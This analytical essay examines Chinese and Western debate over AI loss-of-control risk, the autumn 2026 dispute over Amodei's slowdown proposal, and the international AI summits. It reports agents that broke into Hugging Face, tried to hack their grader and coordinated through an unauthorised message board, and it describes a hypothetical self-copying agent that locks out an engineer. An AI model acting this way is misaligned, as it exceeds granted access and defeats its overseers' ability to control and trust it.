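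Some Chinese laboratories may believe in the danger but expect others to deal with it. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies China, told Thompson that these laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. That approach depends on the Americans succeeding and sharing what they learn. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had yet solved the problem of monitoring and aligning advanced AI. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) published a long and sympathetic account of his essay, *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026).

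Guancha's account is also a good answer to the more basic objection that a machine can only do what people designed it to do. Zhou Li (2026), in an essay for a Beijing reading society, calls AI "first of all" an advanced tool that humans created, and tools do not usually escape human control. But Guancha uses Pachocki's comparison to explain that engineers grow a modern model more than they design it. They choose the data and the training method, but nobody can read the resulting weights line by line like an ordinary program. In that sense, a model can follow its training perfectly and still do something its makers never intended.

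The popular science writer Fang Zhouzi (2026) takes a position in between. He thinks people who expect a superintelligence to exterminate humanity have seen too much science fiction, because present AI has no real intelligence. But he considers a disastrous loss of control possible and increasingly likely, since AI can now write programs and companies want to let it rewrite itself. He compares this self-rewriting to biological evolution, which nobody directs. It is at least consistent to think that AI lacks intelligence and could still escape control, since a virus has no intelligence and can be very hard to contain.

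### Distrust of the people giving the warning

Many Chinese engineers object more to the Americans who warn that AI could escape human control than to the warnings themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI and supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips. When he called for slower development in September 2026, the Chinese government rejected the idea, and many in the Chinese industry assumed that he wanted to protect his company's lead.

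*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post from the same month by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that spread widely in China. Liu expects AI to equal him at his own speciality within a year. He compares the industry to an arms race in which everyone is determined to destroy themselves, and says he has no choice but to join in. But his greatest fear is that a few companies will own the best AI while everyone else has much weaker versions. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Most online commenters supported him, and some called Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's talk of major risks alarmist.

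Liu proposes giving everyone access to powerful AI, openly and cheaply. This would reduce the danger he cares about but could increase the risk of losing control of AI, since nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to misbehave.

Zhang thinks Chinese observers underestimate how sincere the Americans are. Political analysts in Beijing search company accounts and opinion polls for the real motive, and often miss that the Americans believe what they say. When Zhang explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years, the man found it almost too simple to believe.

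### What surveys show

There is little public polling in China on whether AI could escape control. The most detailed evidence is a survey from April 2024, which Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, conducted among 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities. They recruited through message boards that only current students can use and paid each participant a small sum. They compared the answers with polls of American adults:

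| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Support a pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems | 35% | 51% to 61% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 67% |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 44% |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 55% to 82% |

The ranges for Americans come from polls that worded their questions differently. The third row is also a rough comparison, because the students agreed or disagreed with a statement while the Americans judged how likely AI was to cause extinction.

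Four-fifths of the students expected AI to do more good than harm. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans in a similar poll also ranked AI last. The students were more worried than American adults about how AI would affect their own lives. About 49% of the students worried little or not at all about this, compared with 72% of American adults.

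Fear may have influenced some of the answers. To receive the money, students had to give their WeChat identities, which the police can trace. Corvino and Li were most concerned about the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where the majority agreed with the government. But students most often chose surveillance and loss of privacy as the AI risk that concerned them most. People too frightened to be honest would probably have chosen something else.

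More recent international polls have surveyed the general public, but with vaguer questions. In a 2024 poll by the research company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The public relations firm Edelman found in late 2025 that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. These figures are also weaker evidence of views on extinction than they seem, because someone can like a translation app and still think a future system might escape control. Both polls came before the break-ins of summer 2026.

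### How Western warnings reach Chinese readers

In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, examined how Chinese media covered four long Western essays that predicted superintelligence within a few years. Duff collected 61 Chinese sources, including news articles, WeChat posts and discussions on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. More than 20 were about *AI 2027*, a scenario of an American-Chinese race to superintelligence, and more than 20 were about Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Thirteen were about *Situational Awareness* and six were about *Superintelligence Strategy*.

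Some 85% of the sources were neutral, taking no position on the essay. Duff describes the response as generally serious and sympathetic. One Zhihu user, for example, compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car has gone over a cliff. But a neutral summary does not show that its writer or readers agreed with the warning. People who summarise an essay of many thousands of words are also likely to be those who found it interesting.

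Only 43% of the sources mentioned the rivalry between the United States and China, which was central to all four essays. The figure was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Amodei describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A financial news company translated almost all of that essay but left out the paragraph about the Party. A recruitment firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

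Duff attributes most of the omissions to cautious editors rather than government orders, because the original essays were freely accessible in China and some sources discussed the rivalry openly. Editors may also have thought their readers were more interested in technology than in geopolitics. Many readers came to know Amodei as a thoughtful man worried about dangerous machines (one WeChat account called him "gentle and elegant"), but would have learned much less about his views on their government. This might help explain why some were so angry when they discovered those views later in the year, though nobody has tested this explanation.

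The audience was large but specialised. Each of the two most popular essays probably had over a million readers in total, while more than 500 million people in China used AI products, by Chen Yixin's figures. Duff argues that these readers have disproportionate influence because Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers pass foreign ideas to the people who write regulations. The 2025 framework's mention of a leap in intelligence would fit that account, although it doesn't show which foreign texts the drafters had read.

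### Why there is so little public alarm

China's recent history gives people reasons to welcome new technology. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) places the country's approach to AI within a long effort to use science to drive development. When Beijing opened its first modern underground line to the public in 1984, murals in one station celebrated ancient Chinese astronomy and the invention of paper, printing, the compass and gunpowder. People who rode that line as students have since seen incomes rise greatly as new technologies arrived. In Ipsos's polls, Indonesians and Thais are nearly as optimistic about AI as the Chinese, and Indonesians can campaign and vote fairly freely. This suggests that economic growth explains Chinese optimism better than censorship does.

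The state has not hidden warnings of human extinction from AI either. On 10 September 2026, the website of a Party newspaper carried a Global Times report, translated by Cowhig, that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Chinese people can read such warnings but can't easily organise around them. Censors are most anxious to prevent collective action, such as a group calling marches outside Alibaba's data centres, and no opposition party can win votes by promising to slow AI down. People who worry privately may also believe that few others share their concern.

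China also has other priorities. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry shortages and Beijing's policies push Chinese developers towards kinds of progress other than the most advanced models. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi expects AI to improve a huge number of industries, whereas Americans fit every new result into a story about approaching AGI. China's leaders have not spent years expecting AGI. Because China sees itself as behind, being cut off from American technology is also a more immediate danger to it than being overpowered by its own AI.

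Growth probably explains most of the optimism in the polls, and the limits on campaigning explain why people who are worried have so little visible effect. But the government can act without waiting for the public to become alarmed. If Xi decided that companies must prove they can switch off their most powerful models, few of the students in the 2024 survey would be likely to object, since only 6% of them opposed government regulation of AI.

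## The dispute of September to November 2026 over slowing AI

In September 2026 the head of a leading American AI company called for AI development to slow down. The Chinese and American governments both objected, for different reasons.

### The essay of 12 September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his website. The frontier is the industry's name for the most capable models. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because models were then too limited to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers have plenty to study. He believes that with an extra year or two before models become critically powerful, researchers could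 greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents that behaved just as badly could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

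His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, as some banks do for the supervisors who work inside them. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Amodei conceded that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
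3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

Training would continue under this plan, but companies would spend more time making each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

Amodei also wanted to keep China behind. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres outside China. He also wanted action against Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and that his measures could significantly widen the American lead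 over the next three to five years.

Elon Musk of SpaceX replied "Dario is right" within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps.

### Beijing's replies

On 14 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. The question was about fear of China, though English-language readers could easily take his answer as a dismissal of all warnings about AI.

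The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. That same day, Donald Trump rejected the idea of slowing down.

The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. It accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and shut China out of global AI governance. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", an argument that works only if loss of control is a real danger.

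On 18 September the paper published the results of an investigation, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026). Its reporters compared what the American executives said with what their companies were doing, and concluded that the real motive was to keep control of the market. Most of their evidence came from Western news reports. Amodei's essay appeared the day after the disclosure of Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such sale in history. The company hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. It had also agreed to buy enormous amounts of computing power:

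| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Lambda | $35 billion |
| Nscale | $45 billion |
| Amazon Web Services | More than $100 billion over ten years |
| SpaceX | About $1.25 billion a month |

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. The reporters argued that a company that believed in slowing AI down would have slowed its own work first.

The Chinese analysts they interviewed suggested several ways the leading companies might profit. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought Anthropic could present disappointing revenue growth to investors as responsible leadership. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that compulsory audits and safety tests would slow newcomers more than established companies, which can absorb the cost.

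Some Americans made similar accusations. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

### Washington's replies

Trump said on 14 September that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. He also said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there, because "whoever wins AI wins". These are separate objections to slowing AI, since a president could accept that AI might escape human control and still refuse to slow it down if he thought losing to China would be worse.

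In June, however, Trump had signed an executive order that encouraged developers to let the government and some operators of critical infrastructure use advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The framework for these reviews was voluntary and confidential. Three days before Amodei's essay appeared, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter released by ARI (2026), an American organisation that campaigns on AI policy.

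Xi visited the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) says the two had discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing. In September they agreed to a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

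On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

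The White House was considering whether to give these commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. On 3 December it announced some deadlines, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies were to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and minimum standards for internal controls were due by the end of January 2027.

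Like Amodei's plan, the Accord brings in outsiders to check on the companies, but it lets the companies develop AI as fast as they like. An auditor might find that a company had tested a model badly, but would have no limit on the pace of development to enforce.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Sceptics in several countries have combined these objections to argue that the danger must be exaggerated, because the companies that warn about AI would gain from a slowdown and the proposal would hold China back.

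The companies do have something to gain. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its technology will decide the future of civilisation. Politicians then give it more attention, and investors value it more highly. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that cheap Chinese open-weight models were taking business from companies like Anthropic, which keep the weights of their best models private. New restrictions on Chinese companies would help Anthropic, whether or not they improved safety.

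It is less clear that Anthropic would gain from the slowdown itself. Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race. A leader that expects rivals to catch up would want everyone to stop where they are. But if AI is now speeding up AI research, the leader has the best AI to do research with and can expect to pull further ahead, so it would lose the most from a speed limit. The contracts for computing power are also mixed evidence. They show that Anthropic was still expanding, but a company that owes SpaceX about $15 billion a year needs its revenue to keep growing.

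The Global Times described Musk, Altman and Amodei as fierce rivals who had suddenly agreed, but under the same contract Anthropic was making large monthly payments to one of Musk's companies. His support is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if he were only a competitor.

Anthropic's failure to slow down on its own does not prove that Amodei was insincere. A company that slows down while its rivals carry on loses customers and staff, and the world may be little safer, so a sincere company might wait until it could count on others to slow down too. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would behave the same way, so this evidence does little to settle whether he was sincere.

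### What the proposal would do to China

Amodei himself said that the proposal would burden China. Anthropic had already expressed this aim in an earlier publication about possible futures in 2028, in which it called for tighter export controls and action against Chinese copying of American models. It also said that the United States would be most likely to succeed in safety talks with China if it kept its advantage in computing power.

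Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, sees a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei says that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation, yet he asks for measures meant to slow China whether it cooperates or not.

A hypothetical example shows why Amodei wants both a slowdown and chip controls. Suppose Chinese companies are eight months behind American ones. If the Americans work at half speed for a year while the Chinese continue at the Americans' former pace, the Americans make six months' worth of progress and the Chinese make twelve, so the gap shrinks to two months. Leavy (2026) raises roughly this worry in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and thinks Trump was right that whoever wins AI wins. Chip controls are supposed to slow the Chinese companies as well, so that the Americans can be careful without losing their lead.

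The Global Times and Leavy disagree about which country the plan would help, partly because they focus on different halves of it. Slowing AI without chip controls would help China, while chip controls alone would hurt it.

But an eight-month gap would have been enough to let the United States be cautious without losing its lead, and Amodei wanted to widen it. He could reply that a bigger lead would leave more time for safety work, but Chinese officials are unlikely to welcome a safety plan in which they fall further behind. The plan also gives them a practical reason to refuse inspections, which might reveal how well the chip controls are working.

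The American government rejected a slowdown but tightened the chip restrictions further in November, which made the plan look even worse from Beijing. The United States had been restricting chip sales for years, so the essay may not have caused this. But a Chinese official who suspected in September that only the part of the plan aimed at China would survive was largely right.

### From the motive to the danger

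All this is a good reason to distrust the proposal, though the size of Anthropic's share sale doesn't affect whether an AI agent will obey an engineer. A government that wants safer AI should certainly not let Anthropic write the rules, but it might accept the evaluators and refuse the chip controls, or exempt small companies from expensive audits.

The formula for judging the applause of a frightened crowd, p / (p + (1 − p)q), also works for the companies' warnings. If the companies always warn about a real danger, p is the chance, before any warning, that the danger is real, and q is the chance that they would warn even if it weren't, because warnings are good for business.

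Suppose p is 10%. If the companies would rarely give a false warning, so that q is 20%, the warning raises the estimate to 36%. If they would give the same warning regardless, q is 100% and the estimate stays at 10%. Someone who trusted the companies and then learned of their motives should lower their estimate from 36% back to 10%. No value of q brings the estimate below 10%, because a worthless warning is not evidence of safety.

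So the argument from motive can justify ignoring Amodei, but the question then has to be decided on other evidence. Evidence of the break-in at Hugging Face doesn't depend on his word. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR has an interest too, since Amodei names it as the kind of organisation that should put evaluators inside companies. But commentators on the website of the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, who have no reason to help Anthropic sell shares, also treated the incident as a warning.

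Distrust matters more for Amodei's predictions. The agents did attack computers they had no legitimate reason to access, but the claim that a similar group could take over the internet within six to twelve months is his own judgement. Readers who doubt his motives have good reason to give that forecast less weight until someone independent has examined it.

The leading Chinese critics mostly did not call the danger imaginary. Liu Shaoshan said that people should take the long-term risks seriously, and the Global Times accepted that there were legitimate safety concerns for the world to discuss. Trump came much closer to dismissing the danger when he called the concerns exaggerated. Motives can explain his position too, since he has promised to beat China at AI and so has reason to play down the dangers of the race. The Global Times used the last part of its investigation to praise Chinese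 open-weight models, which it said made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. All the participants had motives for their claims, but those motives are not enough to refute the claims.

### The warners' reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. It had also begun working with embedded evaluators, as promised in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei also disclosed a delay in the company's training.

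He now wanted a law requiring companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also control the general pace of development and set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over all AI research. A law would address part of the charge of hypocrisy, because it would bind both Anthropic and its rivals.

His broader defence is what he calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some good engineers join the company because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He admits that staying ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. He still rejects a complete stop, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes,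 it would stop.

Critics can reply that this defence is convenient for Anthropic, because it makes the company's commercial success part of its safety plan, so almost any decision to expand can count as responsible. Amodei's evidence for the sacrifices is a link to one of his own posts on X. The training delay is better evidence, because it required Anthropic to give something up, but a company can postpone one model and still move faster over the year. His proposed law would also be easier for large companies to comply with than for small ones, unless its requirements depended on how powerful a company's models are.

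Karpf makes a stronger objection, which applies even if Amodei is sincere. He agrees that commercial competition can make the risks worse and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. But he asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself, and argues that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop giving him so much power. On this view, greater danger is a stronger reason not to leave the decisions to the companies. Amodei might accept some of this, since he is asking for a law and outside evaluators, but they would still disagree about whether a company should race to build something its chief executive considers so dangerous.

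The evaluators could settle some of the dispute about sincerity if they can report what they find without Anthropic's permission, because outsiders could then compare the company's promises with its behaviour. Critics will be right to treat the scheme mainly as publicity if Anthropic can edit or withhold the reports.

### The contest over what counts as a risk

According to an essay on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, defining AI risk has become part of the rivalry between the two countries. The autumn's events fit this view well, because each definition implies that a particular party has to change.

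Each government has favoured a definition of the greatest AI risk whose remedy would burden the other side. If the greatest risk is that an authoritarian state will have the best AI, the remedy is to stop selling chips to China. If it is that a few companies will monopolise the technology, as Chen Yixin suggested in his list of six risks, the remedy is to drop the export controls and give models away. Loss of control is more awkward for both governments, because serious precautions would fall first on the American companies with the most capable models but would also have to cover Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

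The two governments have even differed over what to call the technology. After the September summit, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the official Chinese account of their next meeting, Trump said "super intelligence" and Xi said "artificial intelligence".

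The two sides also stressed different risks that September. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that, in China's account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions. The incident at Hugging Face happened without anyone misusing the agents, so a dialogue that covered only misuse would have left it out.

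However, the risks remain a matter of fact even when governments compete to define them. Engineers in Beijing and San Francisco could give the same model the same instruction to shut down, and they should get much the same result. Governments can argue about which tests matter most and who should pay for them, but a test that both sides could repeat would make it harder to dispute the danger itself.

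### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on 19 November, talking for about an hour during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. They were friendly in public but still disagreed about AI chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The latest American restriction took effect the same day. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the data centres are outside China.

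Three days earlier, a reporter had asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups, China News Service reported.

News reports suggested that the leaders had agreed on joint guardrails, but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported that they had not discussed exactly what superintelligence meant.

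The official Chinese account, which Xinhua published that afternoon, does not use the word "guardrails". In it, Xi devoted one sentence to AI, after Taiwan, trade, drugs and telephone fraud. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's *anquan* risks, and always keep AI under human control. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the phrase could cover an agent that ignores its engineers or a chatbot that helps dissidents. The reference to human control makes the first reading more likely. In the same account, Trump listed super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a subject for more cooperation.

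Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This was consistent with his government's refusal to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in 2025.

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most specific American description of an agreement in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Xinhua's account does not mention this. Such an agreement would go further than the one Xi and Joe Biden reached in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

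But Bessent described the commitment in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no major military operation should start without a human. If a general approved an air-defence operation and an AI system then chose which aircraft to shoot down, the general's approval would satisfy the second version, but the first might require a person to approve every target. Neither version would help much if the system did not follow its orders.

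Neither Xinhua nor Bessent named a test for whether a system was under human control, a limit on how capable it could be, anyone who would check compliance, or a consequence for breaking the agreement. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations between their countries, which could eventually include such details. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on advanced technology. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce was set to expire on 10 January.

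## International AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Long before Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, dozens of governments had begun meeting to agree on its risks. Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted the next three. Each summit ended with a declaration for governments to sign, but none is legally binding.

The table compares the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the Paris statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) and the New Delhi declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026).

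| Summit | Wording on catastrophe or loss of control | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China and India | All the countries represented signed |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Severe risks from models that could "evade human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States and India | China |
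| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | None | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China and India | The United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, 18–19 February 2026 | None | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia | No leading AI power |

The rising number of signatures is a poor measure of growing agreement. Britain invited a small group to a closed event, while India held an open summit. It is also easier to collect signatures for a text after removing the parts that anyone might object to.

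### Catastrophe at Bletchley, oversight in Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, focused the first summit, at Bletchley Park, on frontier models and invited China, although some members of his own party objected. The signatories of the summit's declaration distinguished deliberate misuse of a powerful model from unintended problems of control. They accepted that either could be catastrophic, but did not mention extinction. They also addressed bias, privacy, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries.

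Signing the Bletchley Declaration did not commit anyone to testing. A smaller group took up testing on the summit's second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China and India were not in it. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the same ten countries and the EU. Leaders in Seoul also supported national AI safety institutes, which test models for governments, in a declaration that the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published.

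The text from the larger group of ministers in Seoul was the most explicit of the four about loss of control. The ministers recognised that a model might get round its safeguards, deceive or manipulate people, or copy and adapt itself without human approval. The imaginary agent that copied itself inside a power company and cancelled an engineer's password would fit this description.

The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. One such threshold might be a model's ability to copy itself to another computer without help. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. They included China's Zhipu, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement.

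The hosts, South Korea and Britain, had made innovation and inclusivity priorities of the summit alongside safety. The ministers gave each priority its own section in their statement, and innovation and inclusivity came to dominate later summit declarations.

### Paris and Vance's speech

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to attract business, announcing €109 billion of investment in French AI. The final statement is mostly about access to AI, open models, jobs and energy use. In the one paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", which mainly means disinformation. They did not mention the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

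The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Journal quotes his best-known line, that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". According to his *Remarks* (2025), his government wanted American AI to remain the world's "gold standard" and thought that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. It also wanted AI to be free of ideological bias and censorship, and to benefit workers. Vance complained about European rules on online content and privacy.

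Vance also argued that restrictions would unfairly benefit established companies, and Chinese critics of Anthropic made the same argument the following year. The European rules he cited, on misinformation and personal data, have little to do with loss of control over AI, so a government could repeal both and still require a company to show that it can switch off its AI agents.

Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain's official complaint was that the text did too little, while Vance objected to the whole direction of international regulation. Some critics suspected Britain of simply following Washington. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute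 the AI Security Institute.

### India's choice of "impact"

India called the next meeting the AI Impact Summit. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), earlier summits had stressed frontier risks, and India wanted to broaden the focus to include uses of AI that help development. This suited India, which has many software engineers, large digital public services and 22 official languages that AI could serve better, but no company at the frontier.

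The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), about 300,000 people came, and S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said the government had deliberately tried to democratise the event. In NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea that AI is a race between America and China.

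The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Its signatories called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational" and said that understanding its "potential security aspects" was still important. They also recognised the importance of voluntary measures led by industry, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text.

A text like this was easy for Washington to sign. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he complained that the summits' shift from "safety" to "action" to "impact" had been largely cosmetic, since too many international meetings still had an atmosphere of fear. He offered other countries "sovereign" AI, which they would own and run but build largely from American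 products. Brookings reads the American signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation.

The speeches can have had little influence on the declaration's wording, because a draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), is almost identical to the final version. China endorsed the declaration too, although one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* found Chinese attendance "almost nonexistent", because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 endorsing countries and organisations.

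Iran is also on the list. The declaration, dated 19 February, describes AI as a way for individuals to access knowledge and information. Iran began its 88-day internet shutdown on 28 February.

These governments still considered loss of control a risk. A summit declaration includes only what every participant will accept, which can be much less than what most of them believe. China signed the Paris statement five months after publishing a framework that described AI seeking power. India's own AI governance guidelines, from November 2025, list loss of control among the risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented an international scientific report on AI safety in New Delhi.

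### The argument that extinction warnings are a distraction

India's theme drew on an objection that people from India, Africa and Latin America have made for years. It has four premises:

1. AI already harms people in poorer countries, or leaves them out.
2. Governments, researchers and journalists have limited attention, so the time they spend on extinction comes at the expense of these problems.
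3. The present harms are certain, while extinction is speculative.
4. Precautions against extinction would make AI scarcer or more expensive for countries that have little of it.

If all four are true, international meetings should concentrate on present harms and on access.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist born in Ethiopia, and Milagros Miceli, an Argentine sociologist, are among the best-known advocates of the first three. In a 2022 essay for *Noema* with Adrienne Williams, they contrasted doomsday stories about machines going rogue with the millions of badly paid people who label the data that AI learns from. A few months later, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid them. Latin American AI researchers who met in Montevideo in March 2023 asked for systems that respected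 human rights and suited the region's cultures.

India puts more emphasis on access. At the Paris summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance also meant making sure everyone could use AI, especially in the developing world. He mentioned people's worry that machines will become more intelligent than humans, and answered that only humans hold the key to their own future.

Kratsios adopted the fourth premise in New Delhi, where he said that a focus on "speculative risks" isolates developing countries from the AI economy. He was there to promote American exports, and the argument served that goal, much as it serves Chinese companies that give their models away.

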